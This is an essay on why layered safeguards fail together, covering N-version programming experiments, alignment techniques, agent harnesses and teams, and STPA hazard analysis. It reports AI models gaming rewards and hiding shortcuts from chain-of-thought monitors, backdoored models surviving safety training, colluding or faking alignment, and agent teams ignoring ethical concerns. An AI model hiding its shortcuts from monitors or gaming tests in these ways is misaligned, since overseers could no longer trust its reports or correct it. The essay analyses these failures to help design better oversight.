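In *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, Leveson lists independent failures as a requirement of probabilistic risk assessment, the method used in WASH-1400. The method requires only that analysts use the right joint probability of the failures, but they may have no good way to estimate it, so her objection still partly holds.

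### Eckhardt and Lee's model

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) mathematically analyzes N-version programming, in which several teams write a program to the same specification and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. Eckhardt and Lee imagined a large population of programmers. They proved that programs by randomly chosen members of this population fail independently only if the share of programmers whose program would fail is the same for every input that has a chance of occurring.

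A low failure rate does not imply independence. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the general point with two coins that each land tails 40 per cent of the time under one condition and 60 per cent under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26 per cent of the time, not the 25 per cent expected if they were independent.

The difference can be much larger for reliable programs. Eckhardt and Lee chose a hypothetical spread of difficulty that they thought reasonable, in which the average version failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. Getting the majority to be wrong on fewer than one in a billion inputs would take five versions if failures were independent, but 17 in their model.

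If program versions decide by majority vote and most programmers would get a particular input wrong, each added version makes it more likely that the majority will be wrong. In a stack of safeguards, any one of them can stop the harm, so in this model an extra safeguard never raises the joint miss rate, though it may hardly lower that rate.

Versions drawn at random from one population cannot, on average, fail together less often than independent versions would, because a variance cannot be negative, but deliberately diverse versions can. If two safeguards have different chances, t₁ and t₂, of missing a given case, the rate at which both miss a case is the product of the mean chances plus their covariance. The covariance is positive if both chances tend to be high on the same cases, and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low.

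Suppose a tenth of the cases are still hard for each safeguard, but engineers have built the two so differently that no case is hard for both. Each still misses 10 per cent, but together they miss only about 0.2 per cent, a fifth of the 1 per cent expected if their failures were independent. In the extreme case, which Eckhardt and Lee also mention, two programs fail on different inputs and so never fail together.

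A less reliable safeguard can therefore be the better one to add. In the example, adding a second copy of the first safeguard, with the same hard cases, left a joint miss rate of 8.3 per cent. Adding instead a safeguard that misses 30 per cent of both hard and easy cases would reduce the joint rate to 3 per cent.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Eckhardt and Lee had almost no data on how much difficulty varies between inputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a direct test, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, to write the same program without discussing it with one another. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 tests, so that testing would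 not filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. That happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. Programs from both universities often failed on the same inputs, so habits shared by students at one university do not fully explain the joint failures.

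Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either mistake. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

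They concluded that independence did not hold for this program, but allowed that it might hold for others and that N-version programming could still be useful. Students wrote the programs, which were only 327 to 1,004 lines long.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the technique, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered them nearly five years after first presenting the results, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

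The critics blamed the joint failures on a "casual programming process" and too little testing. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They conceded that one of those comparisons might be unfair because the UCLA team may have picked difficult inputs. Eckhardt and Lee had already shown that even good programs need not fail independently. To support their claim, the critics needed an experiment in which a stricter process reduced joint failures, and Knight and Leveson said nobody had done one.

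The UCLA group also reported only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed from six programs before acceptance. Knight and Leveson pointed out that different faults can make programs fail on the same input. In their own experiment, faults in apparently unrelated parts of two programs often did so.

Mark Joseph, one of the former students, raised a stronger objection. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if a majority of versions make the same error, because the system can detect the disagreement if they give different wrong answers. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. That is true of a flight control program, but their 1986 paper describes a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever they disagreed. Their count of joint failures overstates the danger for systems that can stop safely.

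A later NASA study supported their main result. Researchers tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. One of the researchers, John Kelly, had been among the critics.

Voting still helped in the 1986 experiment. On average, a single version failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000, while a group of three failed on about 4 in 100,000, a rate roughly 17 times lower. If the versions had failed independently, voting would have lowered the rate by a factor of more than 600.

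### The same experiment with AI programmers

In 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five vendors. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post comparing the two experiments, the agents wrote 69 programs from the 1986 specification. Twenty-one failed the acceptance test, and the agents got no chance to fix them. The table gives the number of inputs, out of a million, on which two or more programs failed.

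| | Programs written | Expected if independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 27 | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal (2026) | 23 | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python (2026) | 23 | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust (2026) | 23 | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs seem to have failed less often than the students', but in Pascal and Rust they failed together about 70 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. The totals for the three languages are almost the same, which suggests that mostly the same inputs were hard in all three. Buying a second program from another AI vendor may therefore add much less protection than one would expect from its failure rate alone.

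All the programs came from one specification, which may have contributed to the shared mistakes. According to Shape of Code, no known published study separates this effect from the others. The experiment also tested programs for a radar problem, so it is only indirect evidence about filters and monitors for AI models.

### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether the methods that are supposed to make AI models safe would fail under the same conditions. They compare seven techniques:

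- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the answers they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another AI model does the rating, using a written set of principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner.
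- **Representation engineering:** researchers find the internal activity that goes with a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but does not pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and developers use the combined results to train a stronger system.

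For each technique, they consider seven conditions that might make it fail.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail |
|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost or the loss of performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| A model learns early on to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
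| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Training on one narrow, harmful task makes a model misbehave widely | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

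The table omits three entries that Dung and Mai rate as unclear: the cost of debate, how Scientist AI would cope with extreme capabilities, and how it would cope with collusion. They contradict themselves on iterated amplification. They write that it may be prone to deception and collusion, but their own table lists it as prone to neither.

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are easy to add to how companies already build models, but all three may fail under the same five conditions. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone would be very risky. They suggest combining debate with representation engineering, because only the last condition in the table threatens both. But they know of no highly capable general system trained with debate.

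Their analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. It suggests which cases in the formula might be hard, but not how common they are or how large t is. Two techniques that are both vulnerable to a model faking good behaviour might still fail on different models. The comparison covers only ways of training or designing a model, not monitoring or safety tests, which Dung and Mai regard as promising extra layers. The maker of an AI product therefore can't use it to work out how much its filters and human reviewers overlap.

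In one experiment, researchers deliberately trained a model to misbehave whenever its prompt contained a certain trigger. Training on human feedback, good examples and adversarial prompts together failed to remove this behaviour. This is direct evidence that layers of protection can fail together. It counts against assuming that three standard techniques give three separate chances of success, but it does not show how often they would fail on ordinary models.

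### When one safeguard weakens another

The formula assumes that adding a safeguard does not weaken the others. NASA had found that the leak test weakened another safeguard by blowing holes in the shuttle's putty, and Google found a similar problem while training an AI model.

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. In training, a model sometimes learns to get a high score by a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without making it work. Researchers call this reward hacking. The plan often appears in the written reasoning, so a second model can read it and raise an alarm. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that, during the training of an advanced model, an ordinary language model with suitable instructions was very effective at spotting reward hacking this way.

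*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, so anyone who counted only those words would have thought the penalty was working. But the features that mark a solution as a likely shortcut became 26 per cent more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

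If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned would have missed about four times as many as before. If Google had measured that monitor's miss rate before the run, the figure would no longer have been correct.

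This was a small run, and none of Google's production models came from it. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty made the model mention them less. The evidence that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts is weaker, because the increase might have happened anyway as the model learned what earned a high score.

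*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026) reports a related effect in openly available models. The researchers added a common penalty that discourages a model from moving far from its earlier behaviour. Models trained with the penalty learned to take shortcuts while their written reasoning described solving the problem, but they misbehaved less outside the original task than models trained without it. A developer who kept the penalty might therefore get a better-behaved model whose written reasoning was a less reliable guide to what it was doing.

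Google cites its accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Developers who follow this policy can penalise a shortcut only if they recognise it in the finished work, even though shortcuts are often easiest to see in the reasoning.

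## AI agents built from parts that are safe on their own

Developers can change how an AI product behaves without retraining the model, by changing the software around the model. A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To make an agent, developers put the model in a harness that lets it act. The harness consists of memory (facts and lessons from earlier tasks), prompts (standing instructions), skills (reusable procedures) and tools (programs the agent can run, for example to send an email or move money).

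Developers also combine agents into teams. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes how a lead agent in Anthropic's coding product can assign work to teammates, which research, debug and build in parallel. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) defines each agent in a team by its model, its role, its tools, the other agents it can contact, and any initial tasks. The agents in that paper cannot see each other's reasoning, so they learn about each other's work only from messages and shared files.

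Unexpected behaviour can arise when one agent is coupled to its tools and memory, or when several agents interact. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) separates these two kinds of risk.

### Two safe agents and a forbidden result

Suppose a clinic has one agent that can read patients' files but cannot send anything outside the clinic, and another that can email anyone but cannot read the files. Neither agent can leak a file on its own, but the two can if the clinic lets them work together.

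Cosimo Spera proves a theorem about such cases in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. Call reading the files u₁, sending email u₂, and leaking a file f. The clinic's system has one rule, which is that u₁ and u₂ together make f possible:

{u₁, u₂} → {f}

The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything reachable from that set by applying the rules. To compute it, start with the set, add the result of every rule whose conditions the set meets, and repeat until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

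The first agent starts with {u₁}. The only rule also needs u₂, so it adds nothing, and cl({u₁}) = {u₁}. In the same way, cl({u₂}) = {u₂}. Neither closure contains f, so each agent is safe. The pair starts with {u₁, u₂}, which meets the rule's conditions:

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

The pair is therefore unsafe. Combining two safe sets of capabilities can produce an unsafe one, so safe sets are not closed under union. Removing capabilities from a safe set never makes it unsafe, because the smaller set cannot reach anything the original could not.

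The failure requires a rule with at least two conditions. If every rule had only one condition, the pair could reach only what one agent or the other could reach alone, so checking each agent separately would be enough.

Spera grants that the mathematics is not new. Logicians have long known that rules with several conditions behave this way, and security researchers have studied for decades how people combine harmless permissions into a harmful one. The paper's contribution is applying these ideas to AI agents.

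The theorem shows that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe, but an engineer who knows the rules can still check the group. The engineer pools the agents' capabilities and computes the closure of the combined set, which takes time that grows only in proportion to the size of the rulebook. Because the leak can be computed from the parts in this way, it is compositional as well as emergent, like the traffic jam on the circular track. A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), proves that the check is equivalent to evaluating a program in a simple form of Datalog, an established database query language.

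Two of the paper's other theorems are wrong as stated. The three-capability example contradicts one of them, the theorem that adding capabilities brings diminishing returns. Adding u₂ to an empty set gains one capability, while adding it to {u₁} gains two, u₂ and f.

The other concerns minimal unsafe sets, which become safe if they lose any single capability. Spera claims that recognising one is coNP-complete, which would make it impractical for large sets as far as anyone knows. But an engineer can do it by computing the closure of the set, then the closure of each version with one capability missing, which takes eleven quick computations for a set of ten capabilities. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets is harder because there can be so many. If a forbidden result takes 20 steps, and either of two tools will do for each step, there are at least 2²⁰ such sets, or more than a million. Checking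 one particular set doesn't require the full list.

Neither error affects the main theorem. A bigger practical problem is that engineers may not know the rules. Someone who doesn't realise that file access and email together allow a leak will compute a closure without f in it, and assume-guarantee reasoning fails in the same way when nobody has thought of the data bus. The closure also includes everything the agents could do, even if they never would. Many useful assistants can both read private files and send email, so they would fail this test even when they work alone.

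Spera examined 900 multi-tool tasks from two public collections to find out how common joint conditions are. In 42.6 per cent of the tasks, at least one step needed several capabilities at once. This figure describes how the tasks are structured and does not measure harm. In the paper's example, a travel-booking system can look for the best price only after it has the customer's profile, a list of flights and a list of hotels, and there is no reason to forbid the result. Spera had not yet analysed two further collections.

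### Updates that are safe one at a time

Parts of a single agent can also be safe on their own but unsafe together. Some agents have harnesses that change as they work, by storing new memories, rewriting prompts or adding tools. Developers can test each update before accepting it, but accepted updates stay in the harness together.

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that follows a rule that members of an authorised group may use the bank accounts it has on record. One update changes the agent's prompt to add Bob to the group, and another changes its memory to add an account. Neither update alone gives Bob access to that account, because after the first the account is not on record, and after the second Bob is not authorised. After both, he can get into the account. In Spera's notation, the two updates supply u₁ and u₂,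 and Bob's access is f.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice, using pairs of updates to different parts of a harness. They gave the agent the same request with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They used a pair only if the agent behaved safely with neither update, and stayed safe and still did its job with either one alone. They counted a failure if the agent did something unsafe with both updates and the record of its actions showed that the violation came only from the combination. They planted no attacks, and generated the updates with existing methods for self-improving agents.

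They also tested some triples, which required eight conditions each. A triple was eligible only if the agent was safe and useful in all seven conditions with fewer than three updates.

| Benchmark | Updates combined | Combinations tested | Eligible | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 2 | 600 | 157 | 22 (14.0%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 | 182 | 11 | 2 (18.2%) |
| Agent Security Bench | 2 | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) |
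| AgentDojo | 3 | 540 | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent Security Bench | 3 | 681 | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

Agent-SafetyBench yielded only nine eligible triples, too few to analyse.

A developer who had tested every update and every pair would still have missed the 18 failures among the triples. Testing every triple becomes impractical as the number of versions grows. With ten versions each of the memory, the prompts and the tools, there are 300 pairs and 1,000 triples. With a hundred of each, there are 30,000 pairs and a million triples. Even a test of the complete harness can miss a bad combination if no test request uses all its parts.

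The failure rates are weak evidence of how often agents fail in real use, which Zhang and colleagues say they were not trying to estimate. All the AgentDojo pairs came from 60 versions of one banking request, to calculate a refund, and every pair included the same new tool, so the 22 failures may be one or two weaknesses that appeared repeatedly. Two failures among 11 pairs are compatible with a true rate from about 2 to 52 per cent. On Agent Security Bench, every new tool could do something consequential, such as shut down a system, and the tasks did not call for it. All the agents ran on one model, Qwen3-32B, which is far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

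Some of the failures may also be due to chance, because a language model can respond differently to the same request. Suppose an agent misbehaved in one run out of 65, whatever its updates. It would usually pass the three eligibility conditions and then fail the fourth in about one of 65 pairs, which is the rate on Agent Security Bench. An "unsafe" label is therefore not enough to show that the updates really interacted, and records of what the agent did are needed. A record of Bob using his new authorisation to open the newly added account would be convincing.

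Zhang and colleagues also built a monitor that avoids testing every combination. It keeps a map of which memories, prompts, skills and tools might interact. After each update, it looks for possible new interactions near the part that changed, and a smaller language model discards the implausible ones. If all the parts of a mapped interaction are in use when the agent is about to act, the monitor checks the action first.

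With the monitor running, failures among the eligible pairs fell from 43 to 3. The monitor checked between a fifth and a third of the actions and added 20 to 33 seconds to each task. Checking every action left one failure but added 80 to 140 seconds per task, and the agents completed about as many tasks with either approach. Two earlier methods, which test changes to the harness instead of monitoring it as it runs, left 12 and 14 failures.

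These results probably overstate how well the monitor works, because its safety check used the same criterion as the benchmark that scored it. A company would have to write its own criterion for each product, and the monitor would let through any harm the criterion left out. It can also miss an interaction that is not on the map.

### The order in which agents speak

In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that interaction topology determines whether a group of AI agents is safe. Interaction topology is the pattern of who sees whose work, in what order, and who decides. They also argue that larger or better aligned models will not solve the problem. An aligned model has been trained to behave as its developers intend, for example by refusing harmful requests.

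The experiment used 5,760 invented loan applications, covering every combination of 12 names with a few values each for age, visa status, income, credit score and loan size. Four agents running on the same model assessed each application, with prompts that cast them as a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. In the sequential arrangement, each agent read the opinions of those before it, and the last one made the decision. Four agents can speak in 24 orders. The table gives the share of applications approved, using figures from the paper's appendix. The paper's main text gives narrower ranges.

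| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | 21.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | about 21 |

Approval rates tended to be lowest when the risk manager spoke first.

In the parallel arrangement, four agents worked separately and a fifth, the judge, combined their opinions. The order of the agents no longer mattered, but with the small model the judge approved 98 per cent of applications, including about 95 per cent of those with low credit scores. Such a system is useless to a lender, and it treats ethnic groups almost equally only because it rejects almost nobody. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did not have this problem, approving 75 per cent of applicants with low scores and 90 per cent of those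 with high ones.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. The applications, prompts and model stayed the same, so the order of the agents must have caused most of the variation in approval rates. A lender that tested one order would know little about how the same agents would behave in a different order.

The results contradict the claim that safety does not depend on scale. Going from the small Llama to the large one cut the range by nearly two-thirds, and only the small model approved almost everybody. The experiment also cannot show that alignment is unimportant, because it did not compare a better aligned model with a worse one. An approval rate does not measure safety, although rates of 36 and 95 per cent cannot both be right for the same applicants.

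Bajaj and colleagues reply that larger models make one problem worse. Agents running on the large models agreed with each other more than 99.9 per cent of the time and almost never corrected an earlier error. Agents running on the small model agreed about 90 per cent of the time and corrected about 20 per cent of errors. The agents on the large models may have followed whichever one answered first, or four copies of a capable model may have reached the same conclusion because they were given the same application. Some probably did follow the first answer, because changing the order of the agents still moved the larger Llama's approval rate by almost 22 percentage points, though order had a larger effect on the small model.

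Security research also provides evidence against a general rule about topology. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of a group's structure depended on the model and the setting. Well-aligned models changed little in most settings. No structure was always safer, and some groups did better than a single agent.

### Teams of aligned agents

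Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, changed both the topology (structure) of AI teams and the model they used, so the effects of the two on behaviour can be compared. They gave teams and single agents 12 tasks in which the most profitable answer was often unethical. Ten were requests for business advice, based on cases in which US regulators took action against companies. The other two asked for programs, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

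Teams of agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher than single agents on business goals but lower on ethics. An AI judge scored the business proposals against the principles Anthropic publishes for its models, and human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also found the teams' proposals less ethical. Single agents refused more requests, and refusals received perfect ethics scores, but this accounted for only about a fifth of the difference in ethics scores.

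Judging by the records, the teams seem to have gone wrong partly because an agent with a narrow job, such as projecting revenue, tended to do it without considering ethics. When other agents raised concerns, their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to those agents. In one programming run, an agent that had designed a fairly balanced way to rank articles later approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation.

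Shen and colleagues then varied the structure of the consulting teams. They sampled 90 teams of 3 to 16 agents, with different roles and lines of communication, and found that structure made little difference, while changing the model made much more. The table gives the gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
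| Business advice | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

OpenAI's models mostly showed no gap. This is only limited evidence that they are safe, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even as a single agent, and GPT-5-mini had trouble working in a team at all.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that only the topology matters, not the model. However, newer models did not close the gap when Srinivasan and colleagues repeated the two programming tasks with five Claude models.

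In their sepsis task, the program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be $1,445, so the agents had to choose between the two goals. According to the task description, a missed case was fatal.

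A single agent wrote the whole program, while in a team a manager divided the work among eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with the two least capable models. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing Mythos Preview alone, or in a team on the news task, would not have revealed the 59-point gap.

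Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it if they did notice. Across the five models, programs written by single agents caught on average about 24 percentage points more of the cases than programs written by teams. Adjusting statistically for these three behaviours reduced the difference to about 4 points.

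That is a correlation, and the AI model that labelled the behaviours knew how each run had turned out. This may have biased its labels, even though it had to quote evidence for each one. The same behaviours explained the gap much less well on the news task. But the explanation fits how the teams worked, since each coder had a module to finish and nobody was assigned to check what the modules did together.

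Asking the coders to review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole program before dividing up the work, and to make one coder responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any file. In Leveson's terms, the team then had a safety constraint and a controller to enforce it. With this remedy, teams matched single agents on the sepsis task with every model. On the news task, they came close with four of the five models, but teams using Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind.

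The remedy changed only the team's instructions, not the model, so Bajaj and colleagues are right that how developers organise agents can matter a great deal. The remedy made one agent responsible for the whole program, a change that might not appear on a map of which agents communicate with each other. Nobody has yet tested this remedy on models from other companies.

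## Assuring a whole AI system

The teams of coding agents did better once one agent had to meet the safety requirements of the whole program. Similarly, a company that deploys an AI agent may have good test results for the model and each safeguard, but it also needs reason to believe these parts will work together in its own business.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice that a supplier emails, compares it with the purchase order and a register of suppliers' bank accounts, and proposes a payment. An employee approves or rejects the payment, and a payment program sends the money if it is approved. The model's developer can report how often the model misreads an invoice, and the company can test whether the program ever pays without an approval. But the company wants to claim something broader, that it pays only what it owes and only to the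 suppliers it owes.

### STPA on an agent that pays invoices

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a hazard analysis based on STAMP, Leveson's account of accidents as failures of control. Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out its four steps in a handbook for engineers.

The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent, which can be anything that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. This company might list losing money and losing a supplier. They then name the hazards, as states of the whole system:

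- **H1:** The company pays money it does not owe.
- **H2:** The company sends a payment to an account that the supplier does not own.
- **H3:** A valid invoice is still unpaid after its due date.

"The model misreads an invoice" is one possible cause of a hazard, so it does not belong on this list. Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who write down causes this early tend to overlook others. Analysts can invert a hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "the company must send payments only to accounts that its suppliers own".

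The second step is to draw the control structure. The finance manager sets the rules and the approver's workload, the approver controls the agent's proposals, and the agent instructs the payment program. Feedback comes back up through payment records and the agent's summaries. For each controller, the analysts write down its responsibilities, what it needs to know to meet them, and how it could find out. For example, the approver is supposed to stop payments to the wrong account, and so needs to know whether the account has changed recently and who confirmed the change. If the approval screen shows neither, the analysts have found a gap before considering any failure.

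In the third step, they take each command in the diagram and look for circumstances in which it would be unsafe. The table applies the four types of unsafe control action to the approver's command to pay.

| Type | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | The approver does not approve a valid invoice before its due date | H3 |
| The controller gives the command | The approver approves a payment to an account the supplier does not own | H2 |
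| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The approver approves a payment before the warehouse has checked the delivery | H1 |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The approver leaves a standing approval for a monthly bill in force after the contract has ended | H1 |

An unsafe command stays in the table even if a later safeguard should catch it. This rule is useful for systems with several layers because the designers of each layer may be tempted to leave a problem to the next.

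The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a safe command might not have the intended effect. A controller may give an unsafe command because it has broken down, follows a bad rule, gets a bad instruction from another controller, or has a wrong process model.

An approver can follow instructions correctly and still approve a payment to the wrong account. Suppose a fraudster gets into a supplier's email and asks the company to record a new bank account. The company's AI agent is designed to update the register of supplier accounts when a request comes from the supplier's own address, so it does. The next day the fraudster sends an invoice for a genuine order, with the new account number. The agent reads the invoice correctly and finds that the order, amount and account all match the company's records. The approval screen shows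 a green tick, which its designers defined as "account matches the register". The approver checks the order and the amount, as instructed, and would reject the payment only if they were wrong or the tick were missing. The approver therefore approves it, and the program sends the approved amount to the approved account.

Every component met its specification, but the fraudster still got the money. The approver thought the tick meant that somebody had confirmed the account, when it meant only that two emails from the same person agreed. The operators at Three Mile Island similarly misread their valve light. A more accurate model would not have prevented the fraud. The company could instead require an employee to phone the supplier, on a number already on file, before a new account enters the register.

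A safe command can also go wrong after the approver has given it. Suppose the approver approves invoice 48 for £1,200. Before the money goes out, the supplier mistakenly sends a new version with an extra zero. The agent uses the latest version of the invoice, and the payment program checks that invoice 48 has an approval, both as specified. The company pays £12,000, which nobody approved. Tying each approval to the amount and the account, as well as the invoice number, would prevent this.

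These scenarios also suggest what evidence the company should collect. Its staff could plant a fraudulent change of account and follow it through the whole process. They could also keep a record of the phone calls and test whether the agent can alter the register without a call.

### Comparing STPA with older methods

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers ask how each component could fail and what would follow. For the invoice system, they would list a misread amount or a crashed payment program. They could easily miss the fraud, because no component fails in it. A team that drew a fault tree for "money reaches the wrong account" might work back to the altered register, but only if they counted a correct but misleading tick as a possible cause.

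Leveson and Thomas report that many evaluations have compared STPA with these and other methods, and that in all of them analysts using STPA found every scenario the older methods had produced and many more, in much less time. In some cases the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only those using STPA found its cause.

The handbook gives no team sizes, hours or numbers of scenarios for these comparisons, and Leveson is judging her own method. A longer list of scenarios is not necessarily better, because some may be near-duplicates. Hiding a real accident from the analysts is a much better test, since the right answer exists before they start. The test would be more convincing if researchers also assigned similar teams to the methods at random and gave them equal time.

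Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that applying STPA to AI can identify causes of harm that less structured analysis may miss. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, cite two further applications of STPA, one to a system that monitors drug prescriptions and one to face recognition in criminal justice. In both, analysts found previously unrecognised hazards arising from how people and institutions used the system.

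Mylius cites one concrete figure for the effort required, from a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects and estimated that an analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good return on less than a year of one person's work, but the estimate relies on hindsight, and the pilot did not include a fault tree analysis with the same effort for comparison.

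The result also depends heavily on who does the analysis. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had AI models from five developers apply STPA to a car's emergency braking, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. The researchers' software made every model consider all four types of unsafe control action for each command it had identified. But each model first drew its own control structure, so if it left out a controller, it never had to consider that controller's commands.

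The researchers repeated the runs with different random seeds for every model except GPT-4o, and each of these models' counts usually varied by no more than about 12 per cent. But a model can be consistent and still overlook hazards. Nobody had a list of the real hazards to check the answers against, so the longest list may not have been the best. Human analysts may also vary more or less than these models did.

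Tetteh and colleagues then had their tool analyse itself, to see whether it would arrive at eight rules for governing such tools, such as logging every call to the model. The tool arrived at three of the rules with a weaker pair of models and all eight with a stronger pair, although they used a keyword search to identify matches. A company that uses AI to draft its hazard analysis also has to check the AI.

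Leveson and Thomas say that the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete. This claim covers the ways a command can be wrong, but analysts still have to think of the commands, circumstances and losses. The invoice company could fill in every row of its table without considering that a supplier's emails might come from a thief. Bloomfield and Rushby call hazard analysis "not an exact science", and Tetteh and colleagues programmed their tool to flag any analysis described as complete.

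### Trusted checks around an untrusted model

Testing alone can support only modest claims. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system has run for some time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has roughly an even chance of running that long again without failing. If the invoice agent handles 10,000 test invoices correctly, it has about an even chance of handling the next 10,000 correctly, which is ten days' work at 1,000 invoices a day. To show by testing alone that a flight control system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for about 115,000 years.

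Engineers normally get round this by understanding the design. If they have good grounds to be 95 per cent sure that a system has no faults, a successful test makes it likely that the system will then run without failing for about ten times the length of the test. The 10,000 invoices would then support a prediction about 100,000. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody understands the inside of an AI model well enough to have such grounds. They therefore propose trusting the model as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler programs that engineers can fully check. For example, an ordinary navigation system can keep a drone inside a permitted area, whatever commands the AI gives.

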